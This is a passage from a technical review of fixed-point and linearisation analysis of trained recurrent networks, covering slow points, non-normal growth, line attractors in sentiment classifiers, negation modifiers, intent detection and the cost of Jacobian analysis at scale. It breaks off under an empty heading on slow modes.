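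To see whether training produces such curves, the researchers trained plain and gated networks of 64, 128 and 256 units either to remember a direction or to track a heading by adding up turning speeds. All the solutions had a slow set of states with the same shape as the remembered variable. Most were rings of alternating attractors and saddles, but a few had slow oscillations instead. In the two ring networks whose spectra were plotted, the largest eigenvalue stayed near zero along the ring, well separated from the second largest. However, the researchers added noise to the state during training, which they say guarantees this separation, so the result may not carry over to networks trained without noise.

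Networks with similar errors over the 256 steps of a training trial could have very different errors later, as each remembered angle drifted to an attractor on the ring. The average final error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, found an extreme case in a 256-unit network from Driscoll and colleagues. Its apparent ring attractor had one stable and one unstable fixed point, joined by two slow trajectories, so after a long enough delay almost every remembered angle would end up at the stable point.

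Smith and colleagues acknowledge that non-hyperbolic fixed points could be a problem for the theory, but say they haven't caused major trouble in practice. Fenichel's theorem suggests this is because, over the length of a trial, an analysis can treat the slow curve as if it were neutral and still get the memory approximately right. The same analysis can't be used to predict what the network would remember after a much longer delay.

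### How far the linear system stays accurate

Hartman–Grobman gives no distance at which to stop trusting the linear system. Sussillo and Barak use two inequalities instead, for a deviation δ from the point of expansion:

|J δ| > |f(x*)|

|J δ| > |½ δᵀ f″(x*) δ|

The first inequality compares the linear term with the drift, and the second compares it with the quadratic term, where f″ is the second derivatives of the velocity. The quadratic term grows with the square of the distance, so the second inequality normally fails beyond some radius.

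The linear system can be inaccurate even when both inequalities hold. Along the sine-wave generator's orbits, for example, the quadratic term reaches up to half the size of the linear term. The inequalities also ignore cubic and higher terms. In the two-variable worked example, the quadratic term at the origin is zero, so the second inequality holds at any distance along the growing mode, yet the linear system overestimates the velocity of x₁ by a third at x₁ = 0.5. A tanh network without constant terms has the same problem at the origin, because tanh has no quadratic term there. Computing f(x* + δ) directly and comparing it with f(x*) + J δ is a safer check, and it takes only one extra evaluation of the network's equations.

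Small errors in velocity also add up over time. Smith and colleagues tested the standard method on a three-bit memory and on a task that required adding up one of two signals. When they ran the linear systems for many steps, the trajectories diverged from those of the real network, so they had to restart the linear prediction from the network's true state at every step. A linear system that predicts single steps well may therefore fail to reproduce a whole trial.

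### Can one linearise around a slow point?

Sussillo and Barak's two-variable example of a ghost is simple enough to check by hand. Its Jacobian, with eigenvalues 0 and −2, has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). With the drift included, the linearised system is

dδ₁/dt = −δ₁ + δ₂ − a/2

dδ₂/dt = δ₁ − δ₂ − a/2

where a measures how far the system is past the merger of its two fixed points. Subtracting the equations shows that the distance from the slow line δ₁ = δ₂ decays as e^(−2t), and adding them shows that δ₁ + δ₂ falls at the constant rate a.

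Marraffa and colleagues argue that linear approximations are valid near fixed points but not near slow points, and that researchers choose the cutoff for slowness subjectively. They also reinterpret a well-known line attractor in a 100-unit network that decides between two options. With the sensory input off, they found a stable fixed point with a slow curve attached to it, and concluded that the supposed line of slow points was this curve.

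At any state that moves, however slowly, the flow-box theorem applies instead of the Hartman–Grobman theorem, so slow points fall under the flow-box theorem. It provides coordinates in which all nearby trajectories are parallel and move at the same constant speed. Two moving states can therefore look identical in suitable coordinates even if their Jacobians have quite different eigenvalues.

Sussillo and Barak acknowledge that one can write a linear expansion with a constant term at any state, and they use their inequalities to select the states where it is informative. They add that the constant term was negligible in practice. Their argument defends the linear account only for a limited time and only where the inequalities hold.

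In the ghost example, the inequalities hold across the slow line but not along it. Across the line, |J δ| is twice the deviation, so it exceeds the drift even at small distances. Along the line, J δ is zero, so the first inequality fails at every distance. The exact equation for δ₁ also contains −δ₁², which soon matters. With a = 0.01, x₁ takes about 44 time units to fall from 0.7 to 0.3, compared with 80 in the linearised system.

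Even the sign of the slow eigenvalue depends on where the search stops. It is −0.095 at x₁ = 0.6 and +0.105 at x₁ = 0.4. Both points on the slow path have q of about 10⁻⁴, so a search with that cutoff could find either a slowly decaying mode or a slowly growing one. The eigenvalue near −2 hardly changes between the two points. Fast modes at a slow point can therefore be informative, but an eigenvalue near zero needs a check against the network's actual motion. The moving-average network passed such a check for storing a new value, though less well for shifting an old one.

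### Growth before decay

Eigenvalues describe how a deviation behaves in the long run, but even one that eventually shrinks may grow considerably first. For example, suppose the Jacobian M of a step map has rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5). Both eigenvalues are 0.5, but instead of halving the deviation (0, 1), of length 1, M takes it to (2, 0.5), of length 2.06.

| Step | Length of the deviation | Length if it halved each step |
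|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.06 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.02 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.51 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

Changing the second 0.5 to 0.49 shows where the growth comes from. The matrix then has two almost parallel eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (1, −0.005), and the vector (0, 1) equals 200 times the first minus 200 times the second. These large components nearly cancel at the start. Both shrink at every step, but at slightly different rates, so they no longer cancel as closely and a large deviation appears.

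This can happen with any non-normal matrix, meaning one whose eigenvectors are not mutually perpendicular, though the growth may be too weak to overcome the decay. In one step, a deviation can grow by at most a factor equal to the matrix's largest singular value, which is 2.12 for M. In continuous time, some deviation grows initially if the symmetric part of the Jacobian, (J + Jᵀ)/2, has a positive eigenvalue. The matrix is usually non-normal in a trained network. Even if every connection is equally strong in both directions, the matrix W D is non-normal unless all connected units have the same slope.

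Khona and Fiete describe temporary growth in networks dominated by inhibition whose connections are not symmetric. Such networks can have a single attractor at zero activity, yet a perturbation can send activity far from zero before it returns. The Hartman–Grobman theorem allows this, because its change of coordinates may stretch space by any amount. Temporary growth can carry the state out of the region where the linear system is accurate. If the network has another attractor, the state might then cross into its basin and never return, even though every eigenvalue at the original fixed point corresponds to decay.

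### Fixed points that move

All of this assumes a constant input. While the input changes, the deviation from the moving fixed point x* obeys

dδ/dt ≈ J δ − dx*/dt

When the fixed point moves, its motion adds a drift term to the linear system, like the constant term at a slow point. For a single mode with time constant τ, the state lags behind a fixed point moving at steady speed v by a distance of τv. With a time constant of 100 and a speed of 0.01, the lag is 1, which in a tanh network may well be outside the region where the linear system is accurate. The image-classifying network in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* trailed its fixed point by only one step, but a network with slow memory modes can trail much further.

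Fast input changes can also destabilize a network that is stable under every constant input. Suppose two inputs give the same fixed point but different Jacobians, the matrix M above and its transpose Mᵀ. Under either input alone, deviations die out. If the input alternates at every step, two steps multiply a deviation by MᵀM, whose larger eigenvalue is 4.49, so some deviations more than quadruple every two steps. If each input lasts at least five steps, the temporary growth subsides before the next switch and all deviations shrink.

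Kenneth Palmer first extended the global Hartman–Grobman theorem to equations that change over time, according to *Higher regularity of homeomorphisms in the Hartman-Grobman theorem for semilinear evolution equations* (2022). The usual condition is an exponential dichotomy, rather than a condition on the eigenvalues at each moment. In an exponential dichotomy, deviations split into a set that shrinks and a set that grows, both at guaranteed exponential rates over the whole course of the input. The Jacobians at fixed points for separate constant inputs aren't enough to determine whether a network meets this condition.

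Marraffa and colleagues' decision network shows how an analysis of fixed points can go wrong when the input changes. Without sensory input, the network had a stable fixed point near its starting state. With input, it had an unstable point between two attractors, one for each choice. In the original account, the input pushes the state along a line attractor towards the right choice. For one input value, however, the push along the slow curve pointed towards the wrong choice, yet the network still chose correctly because the input had also moved the unstable point, which put the starting state in the correct basin. An analysis that kept the fixed points where they were without input would have predicted the wrong decision.

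### Several attractors at once

A linear system can't have two isolated fixed points, because if the velocity is zero at two states, linearity makes it zero everywhere on the straight line through them. Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023) proved in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets* that, under mild conditions, any continuous map that turns a system with several isolated attractors into a linear one must merge the attractors, even if the linear system has more variables.

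The two-variable worked example shows why. Two states very close together, but on opposite sides of the border between the basins, end at different attractors. In a linear system whose trajectories stay bounded, states that start close together stay close. A continuous map into such a linear system sends the two starting states to nearby points, whose trajectories then stay close. Because the starting states can be as close as we like, the map has to send both attractors to the same point.

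Liu and colleagues cite an exception outside their conditions, a specially constructed smooth system with two isolated fixed points that has a smooth, one-to-one linear description. They also give a linear description of a system with three fixed points that avoids merging the attractors by using a discontinuous map. For systems that meet the conditions, more data doesn't prevent the merging, because the maps that algorithms learn approach ones that merge the attractors as the samples become larger and more closely spaced in time.

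An accurate linear description of the three-bit memory therefore needs a separate linear system around each of its eight memories and a rule for switching between them. Smith and colleagues point out that finding the fixed points doesn't provide that rule. When they tested the standard method, they used the fixed or slow point nearest to the current state.

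## How well does the linear picture explain networks trained on text?

Most of the networks described so far performed tasks researchers had designed, often with inputs that stayed constant for long stretches. Text is a harder test because the input changes with every word and nobody knows in advance what a network should store. In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues achieved the method's strongest early success with text by analysing networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists their work among the studies of recurrent networks that provided a template for later analyses of transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

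### A line attractor for sentiment

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a plain recurrent network and three gated types (the LSTM, the GRU and the update gate network) on each of three datasets: 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Each network reads a review one token (roughly a word) at a time. After the last token, a linear readout turns the final state h into a score, wᵀh + b, whose sign determines whether the review is classified as positive or negative.

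The main example in "Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics" is an LSTM trained to classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews. Two or three directions in state space accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance in its states, whereas the states of an untrained network varied along many more. Positive words such as "amazing" and negative words such as "horrible" moved the state in opposite directions, and neutral words hardly moved it.

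To find out what keeps the state in place between informative words, the researchers set the input to zero and searched for fixed points, starting from states the network had visited. They accepted points with q below 10⁻⁸, where q is the squared change in one step, averaged over the units. A typical unit at such a point changes by less than 0.0001 per token. Even if the drift never changed direction, it would total less than 0.02 over 175 tokens, about the average length of a Yelp review.

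The search found about 500 of these points for each architecture. They lay along a curve whose main direction matched the readout vector w, so a state's position on the curve works as a running score. A network started from a random task state without input almost stopped moving within a few steps, as we would expect if the curve attracts nearby states.

Nearly all modes at these points decay. The slowest has a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, the next two about 100, and the rest less. By the end of a 175-word review, the slowest mode therefore still retains 84 per cent of what the first word contributed to it, while the next two retain about 17 per cent.

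### What one word contributes

The linear system gives a formula for the effect of each word. Let A be the Jacobian of the step map with respect to the state at a fixed point h*, and let B be its Jacobian with respect to the input. The deviation δ = h − h* then obeys

δ(t+1) ≈ A δ(t) + B u(t)

A word u that arrives at the fixed point causes the deviation B u, which becomes Aᵏ B u after k more steps. To separate the modes, write A = R Λ L, where the columns of R are the eigenvectors rₐ, Λ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues μₐ, and L is the inverse of R. Multiplying A by itself k times puts L next to R repeatedly, and each such pair cancels. This leaves Aᵏ = R Λᵏ L, so

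Aᵏ B u = Σₐ μₐᵏ (ℓₐᵀ B u) rₐ

where ℓₐᵀ is row a of L. The vectors ℓₐ are the left eigenvectors of A, and the ordinary eigenvectors rₐ are its right eigenvectors. The number ℓₐᵀ B u measures how much of the word enters mode a, the factor μₐᵏ gives the share that remains k steps later, and rₐ is the direction in which the state stores it.

In a symmetric matrix, the left and right eigenvectors point the same way, but in a non-normal matrix they can differ considerably. Suppose A has rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5). For the eigenvalue 1, the right eigenvector, which is the storage direction, is (1, 0), and the left eigenvector is (1, 1). A deviation of (0, 1) is perpendicular to the storage direction, but its dot product with the left eigenvector is 1. It moves to (0.5, 0.5), then to (0.75, 0.25), and approaches (1, 0). The deviation (1, −1) points partly along the storage direction, but it decays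 to zero because its dot product with the left eigenvector is 0.

If the slowest mode stores sentiment, its left eigenvector should separate positive words from negative ones, and its right eigenvector should point along the curve of fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues confirmed both. They chose positive, negative and neutral words by their weights in a bag-of-words classifier, which adds up a fixed weight for each word. Averaged over 100 words of each kind, ℓ₁ᵀ B u had opposite signs for positive and negative words and was near zero for neutral ones, consistently across the fixed points. The right eigenvector overlapped strongly with the direction of the curve.

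Nearly every combination of architecture and dataset showed the same mechanism. The plain network trained on Yelp differed in having an unstable oscillation.

### From one word to a whole review

The researchers tested the linear approximation by predicting each next state from the network's true current state, using the linear system at the nearest fixed point. The error was around 10 per cent of the length of the state vector. This is a weaker result than it sounds, because the state often moves only a short distance in one step, and the error would be a larger share of that distance.

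One-step errors add up over a whole review, as in Smith and colleagues' tests, and the slow mode preserves them as well as it preserves evidence. With a time constant of 1,000 tokens, a constant error along this mode grows to about 160 times its one-step size over 175 tokens. Independent random errors partly cancel but still grow about twelvefold. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran the linear system for many steps, its trajectory diverged from the LSTM's and it classified reviews much less accurately.

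However, a linear model trained directly on the reviews was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM. A linear system can therefore do this task almost as well, but the Jacobians of a trained LSTM don't provide such a system. *An Operator Theoretic Approach for Analyzing Sequence Neural Networks* (2021) instead fitted a linear map to the states of a GRU sentiment classifier by least squares, and used the map's eigenvectors to show which words in a review mattered.

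How much of the networks' performance does the line attractor explain? The test accuracies that Maheswaranathan and colleagues report, in per cent, give some idea:

| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37 | 88.53 | 79.74 |
| Plain network | 92.96 | 87.08 | 78.09 |
| Update gate network | 95.67 | 87.96 | 77.74 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 86.86 | 80.25 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 86.93 | 80.09 |

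A network that adds up positive and negative words along a line works essentially like a bag-of-words classifier. On IMDB, no recurrent network did better than that classifier, so the line attractor may explain most of what the networks do there. On Yelp, the gated networks beat it by 1.7 to 2.5 points, which counting words can't explain. The researchers speculated that some unknown mechanism detects phrases such as "not bad".

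### Words that change the meaning of other words

In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo looked for that mechanism. They first shuffled the words in each Yelp test review. This lowered the gated networks' accuracy by about 4 per cent, to around the bag-of-words level, so those networks use word order.

A single linear system can't represent negation, because each word's contribution depends on its position but not on the other words. Suppose "good" adds 1 to the score, "bad" subtracts 1, and "not" in front of either adds c. Then "not good" scores 1 + c and "not bad" scores −1 + c. To reverse "good", c has to be −2, but then "not bad" scores −3 instead of +1.

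A nonlinear network can solve the problem if "not" moves the state to a region where the next word has a different effect. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo therefore linearised around the state just after a modifying word, h_mod, and expanded only in the input:

h(t+1) ≈ F(h_mod, 0) + B(h_mod) u(t)

Here B(h_mod) is the input Jacobian at h_mod, which is not a fixed point and doesn't need to be, since the approximation covers a single step. Comparing B(h_mod) with the input Jacobian on the line attractor shows how the modifier changes the effect of any word that might come next.

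The first test used an artificial language in which ordinary words were worth between −2 and 2 points, one modifier doubled the value of the next word, and another reversed the sign of the next four words' values. A GRU trained to track the total had a line attractor, and each modifier pushed the state off the line for as long as its effect lasted. On average, the linear prediction of the next word's effect was about 92 per cent of the effect in the full network.

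At the fixed points nearest to the deflected states, a very fast mode produced the doubling and a rotating pair of modes produced the reversal. Removing the part of the deflection that entered the fast mode eliminated the doubling of "bad", and removing the part that entered the rotating pair eliminated the reversal. The modes of a linear system can therefore carry the memory of a modifier, even though that system can't apply the modifier to the next word.

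Nobody had labelled the modifiers in real reviews, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used the network itself to find them. For each of the 10,000 most common words, they measured how much the word changed the input Jacobian of a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. The words with large effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", as well as "zero", which matters in phrases like "zero stars". After a modifier, the state took 5 to 10 tokens to return to the line.

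Two directions perpendicular to the line captured 96.2 per cent of the variance in these deflections, and negators and intensifiers occupied different parts of the plane spanned by those directions. The deflections decayed with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens. The paper concludes that a modifier's influence lasts for tens of tokens. That seems too long for a typical case, because only about a tenth of even the slower component remains after ten tokens.

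The changes in the input Jacobian also follow a simple formula:

B(h) ≈ B(h*) + Σₚ [mₚᵀ (h − h*)] Cₚ

Each mₚ is a direction in which modifiers move the state, and each Cₚ is a fixed matrix. With three such terms, the formula captured 98 per cent of the variation across modifiers. The extra terms multiply the state by the input, which a single linear system cannot do.

The best evidence for this account comes from an experiment in which researchers removed the state's components in a three-dimensional modifier subspace at every step of every test review. Accuracy fell by about the amount that word order contributes, as measured by shuffling the words. In example sentences, the network still added up the ordinary word values correctly. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace had a negligible effect, so the loss came from these particular directions.

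They also tested whether the mechanism is enough to reach the network's accuracy. They added 400 modifiers to a bag-of-words classifier that each changed the weights of later words by an exponentially decaying amount. These modifiers and special weights for the beginning and end of a review raised the classifier's Yelp accuracy from 93.57 to 95.63 per cent, closing about 90 per cent of the gap to the GRU. However, they fitted the weights to the reviews rather than copying them from the GRU, so the classifier may differ from the network in its details.

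The GRU also gave extra weight to words at either end of a review. Its learned initial state lay off the line and acted much like "extremely" on the first words. Removing the initial state's components in the modifier plane made the GRU misclassify 68 more test reviews, lowering accuracy by 0.17 percentage points. The last words get extra weight, without any interaction between words, because each word excites two modes with time constants of about 7 and 20 tokens, and the responses to the last words haven't had time to decay when the review ends. This second effect is tiny, since adding 50 blank tokens to let the responses decay made the GRU misclassify only 20 more test reviews.

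Current language models face the same problem with negation, and *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) also finds that simple addition can't explain their behaviour. The models carry information about "not" to the position of the negated word and build a representation of its negation, while suppressing the word's original representation.

### Removing modes in other networks

A mode can affect how long a computation takes without changing its result. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) studied networks that solve reasoning problems by repeating the same update. It used the Jacobian to identify a slow oscillation, removed the oscillation from the state once, and let the original network continue. The network settled faster and produced the same output. The Jacobian also predicted how the oscillation would disturb the rest of the state.

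Eigenvalues alone may not reveal which parts of a network matter. In *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, Dräger (2026) rewrote the connection matrices of small tanh networks in a form that separates the eigenvalues from the one-way couplings that make a matrix non-normal. Deleting one of these couplings does not change the matrix's eigenvalues. Some networks trained to replay a sequence performed almost as well after Dräger deleted certain couplings, but other couplings were necessary for accurate replay. The couplings that could be deleted without much harm varied between tasks and between solutions to the same task.

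Some language models have linear modes built into their design. In Mamba, trained parameters set the decay rates of a linear state update. *SparseSSM* (2025) set half of these parameters to zero and found no loss on most zero-shot tasks (those done without examples), although next-word prediction was affected more. Because the parameters are logarithms of the decay rates, setting one to zero gives its mode a standard rate rather than deleting the mode. The result suggests that many of the exact rates don't matter for those tasks, but it doesn't show that the model could do without the modes.

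Intervening at a single step can also fail to show that a direction matters. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested Ouro and Huginn, two language models that pass their internal state through the same layers several times before answering. The researchers removed the direction associated with a concept in the prompt. This direction is not an eigenvector at a fixed point. Ouro kept 71 per cent of its correct answers and Huginn kept 61 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for both when the researchers removed an unrelated word's direction. But when the researchers removed the concept's direction only during Ouro's second loop, Ouro kept all its correct answers because later loops restored the missing content.

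### Detecting what a user wants

Some text classifiers have no line attractor. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) trained plain and gated networks to sort short requests to a voice assistant into seven intents, such as playing music or asking about the weather. Each request moved the state outwards from its starting point, and the final states formed one cluster per intent. The clusters were all roughly the same distance from the starting point, and each intent's readout vector pointed almost exactly at its cluster.

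The researchers then searched for fixed points without input, from more than 25,000 states. They found isolated attractors and saddles:

| Network | Attractors | Saddles with one growing mode | Saddles with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 10 units | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Plain, 16 units | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU, 10 units | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU, 16 units | 3 | 3 | 1 |

None of these networks had an attractor for each of the seven intents. If the list for the 16-unit GRU is complete, running the network on without input would bring almost every request to one of three states, and the readout could no longer distinguish all seven intents. The network gives the right answer because the readout acts before the state settles. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues suggest that attractors are the centres of the regions that represent intents, but this can be true of only some intents.

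The list of fixed points for the 10-unit GRU is probably incomplete. It has six points with an even number of growing modes and six with an odd number. The discrete-time counterpart of the Poincaré–Hopf check normally requires one more even point than odd ones. An earlier version of the study, *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024), says that a saddle separates each pair of attractors in this network. But five attractors form ten pairs, so six saddles can separate only some of them.

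Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues used eigenvalues only to distinguish attractors from saddles, so their results give little evidence about how accurately a linear system would approximate the network as it processes a sentence.

They also trained a 64-unit GRU on questions about air travel, where almost 74 per cent of the examples had the same intent. The network reached 93.7 per cent accuracy overall but failed on every test question about meals, an intent with only six training examples. For most rare intents, the final states didn't form separate clusters. Questions about flight numbers did form a fairly distinct cluster, but the readout vector was poorly aligned with it, and the network classified only two of the eight test questions correctly. The cluster for aircraft questions overlapped its neighbours, but the readout vector pointed at its centre, and the network classified six of the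 nine correctly. This comparison helps separate problems in the recurrent dynamics from problems in the readout, though it relies on very few test questions.

Sentiment classification and intent detection both require one label at the end of a text. A network can accumulate evidence as the words arrive, without storing the words, and a linear readout can then produce the label. These tasks suit linear analysis because a few directions can hold everything the readout needs. Dräger's replay task is more demanding because the network has to preserve the individual items and their order.

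A sentiment network needs only one running total. Earlier work on text classification predicted N − 1 dimensions for N classes, which would be six for the seven intents, but typical networks used four or five, measured as the number of directions that hold 95 per cent of the variance. Fewer than six can be enough because the readout only has to give the correct class the highest score. Even two dimensions could work, with seven clusters spaced around a circle and a readout vector pointing at each one.

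## Why does the analysis become intractable as states and tasks grow?

Sussillo and Barak analysed networks of up to 1,000 units, but they cautioned that "the tasks we trained them on were intentionally simple". They left open whether the method would help with higher-dimensional problems, and expected the answer to depend on the task.

Larger networks and harder tasks can complicate the analysis in four ways. The Jacobian gets bigger, there are more fixed points to find, more inputs need their own search, and there are more slow modes to explain. One of these problems can be enormous while another stays small. For example, a network of 20 unconnected units that each obey dx/dt = −x + 1.01 tanh(x) has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, fixed points, because each unit has three. Nobody could list them all by numerical search, yet the Jacobian is only a 20 by 20 matrix, and understanding one unit is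 enough to understand the whole network.

### The size of the Jacobian

A network with N state variables has a Jacobian with N² entries, and the time to compute all its modes grows as N³. For N = 1,000, the matrix takes 4 megabytes at 4 bytes per entry, and an ordinary computer finds the modes in about a second.

Looped language models such as Ouro and Huginn have far larger states because they keep a vector for every token of the text. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines the size of the state as the number of tokens times the width of the model. With 1,000 tokens and a width of 2,048, the state has about 2 million variables. Its Jacobian has about 4 trillion entries and takes up 17 terabytes. A computer that needs one second for the 1,000-unit network would need about 270 years for this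 one.

Yang and colleagues call computing the Jacobian directly infeasible for large states. That is fair for long texts, but some of their experiments use models of width 512 to add two four-digit numbers. Such a sum takes about 14 tokens, so the Jacobian would fit in about 200 megabytes.

Even for a long text, the eigenvalues are easier to compute than the size of the matrix suggests. These models are causal, meaning that a token's next state depends only on that token and earlier ones. If we divide the Jacobian into blocks, one for each pair of tokens, every block above the diagonal is therefore zero, and the matrix has the same eigenvalues as its diagonal blocks. Here, those blocks are 1,000 matrices of 2,048 by 2,048, which take up 17 gigabytes instead of 17 terabytes. The computer from the example would finish in under three hours. The blocks below the diagonal, through which earlier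 tokens influence later ones, don't affect the eigenvalues, but they make the matrix non-normal, so deviations can still grow for a while as they pass from token to token.

To find only a few leading modes, researchers don't need the matrix at all. If A is the Jacobian of the step map F, its product with a vector v describes how the next state changes when the current state moves slightly in the direction v:

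A v ≈ [F(h + εv) − F(h)] / ε for small ε

Machine-learning software can compute this product exactly, in about the time it takes to run the update a few times. Power iteration uses it to find the leading mode, the one whose eigenvalue has the largest modulus. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by A, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. The leading mode gradually dominates, and the length of A v approaches the modulus of its eigenvalue, which is called the spectral radius.

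Power iteration is slow when the largest eigenvalues have similar moduli, as they often do in networks with long memories. For the sentiment LSTM, it would need about 500 multiplications to shrink the next-slowest modes by a factor of 100 relative to the slowest. If the leading modes are a rotating pair, the vector never converges to one direction.

Krylov methods, such as Arnoldi iteration, keep all the vectors v, A v, A² v and so on, not just the latest. They then find approximate modes among combinations of these vectors by solving a small eigenvalue problem. Fifty vectors of 2 million numbers take up 0.4 gigabytes and can reveal several leading modes at once, including rotating pairs, although strong non-normality can delay convergence. The same software can multiply by Aᵀ to find the left eigenvectors, which show which inputs enter each mode. The search for fixed points can also avoid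 forming the matrix, since the gradient of q is a transposed Jacobian times a vector.

Yang and colleagues use the spectral radius as a penalty during training, so they need an estimate at every training step and run only one round of power iteration to limit computation. They multiply a random vector by A, rescale it and measure how much A stretches the result. This estimate can be far too low. Suppose a network has 1,000 mutually perpendicular modes, one with an eigenvalue of 0.99 and the rest with 0.5. If the starting vector has equal components along all of them, one round gives an estimate of 0.503, which almost completely misses the slow mode, while eight rounds give 0.98.

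The estimate can also be too high when the matrix is non-normal. The matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), which caused temporary growth in an earlier example, has a spectral radius of 0.5. One round from the vector (−4, 1) gives an estimate of 2.06, which would wrongly suggest that the fixed point is unstable.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may be noisy for individual samples, but say it pushes training in the right direction across batches. Averaging reduces noise, but it doesn't correct the error in the 1,000-mode example, because nearly every random start gives the same underestimate. Yang and colleagues also compute the estimate at the model's current state, since finding the exact fixed point during training would take too much computation. A spectral radius below 1 at a state that is still changing doesn't guarantee that the model will settle.

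A connection matrix of low rank also makes the problem smaller. If W has rank R, we can write it as U Vᵀ, where U and V have R columns each, and the Jacobian of the standard network becomes −I + U Vᵀ D. U Vᵀ D has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the R by R matrix Vᵀ D U. At least N − R of the Jacobian's eigenvalues are therefore −1, and the others are the nonzero eigenvalues of Vᵀ D U minus 1. Without input, every fixed point is a linear combination of the columns of U, so the search has R unknowns instead of N.

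A network trained from random connections need not have this property. In Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory, training changed the effective connections by adding a matrix of rank 3 to random connections, which generally have full rank.

### The number of fixed points

A memory for k independent bits must be able to hold any of 2ᵏ combinations. A pulse can flip any of the k bits in each combination, so there are k × 2ᵏ one-bit transitions. Three separate one-bit memories have 27 fixed points, and by the same count k of them have 3ᵏ.

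| Bits | Attractors | One-bit transitions | All fixed points, if bits are separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 27 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20,971,520 | 3,486,784,401 |

The search missed some fixed points even in the three-bit network. Finding every attractor in a 20-bit memory would take about 15 million searches on average, even if every search ended at an attractor and all attractors were equally likely. Random networks with strong connections can have exponentially many fixed points without any task requiring them.

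Each attractor is a memory that the task requires, so a faster algorithm can't reduce the number of attractors. Low-rank connections don't reduce it either, because a network that stores k bits with connections of rank k still has 2ᵏ attractors.

Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, prove a related limit for networks in which only some units are nonlinear. These units output zero for negative input and pass positive input on unchanged, so each on-off pattern defines a region where the network is exactly linear. Each region can hold at most one isolated fixed point, so a network with Q of them needs at least Q regions, and therefore at least log₂ Q nonlinear units. A 20-bit memory with 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) fixed points would satisfy this bound with 32 nonlinear units, but a full description would still need about 3.5 billion regions.

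The method simplifies a network down to this limit where it can. It trains a network with more nonlinear units than the task needs, then makes units linear one at a time, which merges neighbouring regions. It stops before merging two regions that contain different fixed points, then retrains the smaller network. In tests that included two- and three-bit memories, this produced the simplest possible descriptions more often than training small networks directly.

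A researcher could still explain a 20-bit memory without examining every fixed point, by explaining how the network stores and flips one bit and showing that the other bits work the same way whatever else is in memory. Random tests can support the second step. If 300 randomly chosen transitions all behave as predicted, we can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the 21 million transitions behave differently. The same number of tests would be enough for a memory of any size. The tests are necessary because the redundant saddles in the three-bit network suggest that a trained network may not treat its bits separately.

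### The number of inputs

Each constant input has its own set of fixed points, so the sine-wave generator required 51 separate analyses. If an input has m independent components and researchers try 10 values of each, they need 10ᵐ analyses.

Driscoll and colleagues faced this problem in networks that each learned 15 tasks. One part of the input specified the task, and the rest carried the stimuli and signalled when to respond. To find out whether a network used the same fixed points for two tasks, they gradually changed one task's input into the other's, in steps of 5 per cent, and searched for fixed points at each step. If a fixed point moved smoothly throughout the change and its stability stayed the same, they counted it as shared.

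Fifteen tasks form 105 pairs, so comparing every pair in this way would mean about 2,100 searches for a single stimulus in a single phase. Driscoll and colleagues narrowed the candidates by measuring how much each unit's activity varied with the stimulus in every phase of every task, because phases that relied on similar units were likely to share dynamics. Several to hundreds of other fixed points also moved during each comparison, so they usually followed only the one nearest to where the state ended up.

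They found that the networks reused a limited set of arrangements, which they call dynamical motifs. Two tasks that involved remembering a stimulus's category used the same pair of attractors, and several that involved remembering a direction used the same ring. Much larger networks without noise also shared motifs, so the sharing wasn't merely due to a shortage of units.

Two experiments support the claim that the networks use these motifs to perform the tasks. In the first, silencing one group of units impaired only the tasks with a delayed response, and in those tasks it disrupted the fixed points used for responding. In the second, the researchers froze the connections of networks that had learned two tasks and trained only a single input vector for a new task, which required remembering a direction and then responding in the opposite one. Networks that had learned these two skills in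 separate tasks learned the new task about as fast as networks trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that had practised only responses towards the stimulus learned it much more slowly.

When tasks share motifs, an analyst can explain 15 tasks with fewer than 15 mechanisms. But three of the tasks had a phase unlike any in the others. It's also easier to prove that a motif is shared than that it isn't. If a fixed point jumps or disappears while one input changes into another, it might still move smoothly along a different path between the two inputs. Driscoll and colleagues concede that checking every path is impractical.

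The analysis also depends on how the inputs change over time. According to *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, fixed points can explain these networks because the input stays constant within each phase. Driscoll and colleagues say tasks with continuously changing inputs may involve dynamics that their analysis doesn't capture well. They also suspect that the motifs reflect the common parts they used to build the tasks, so less related tasks might share far fewer motifs.

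### The number of slow modes

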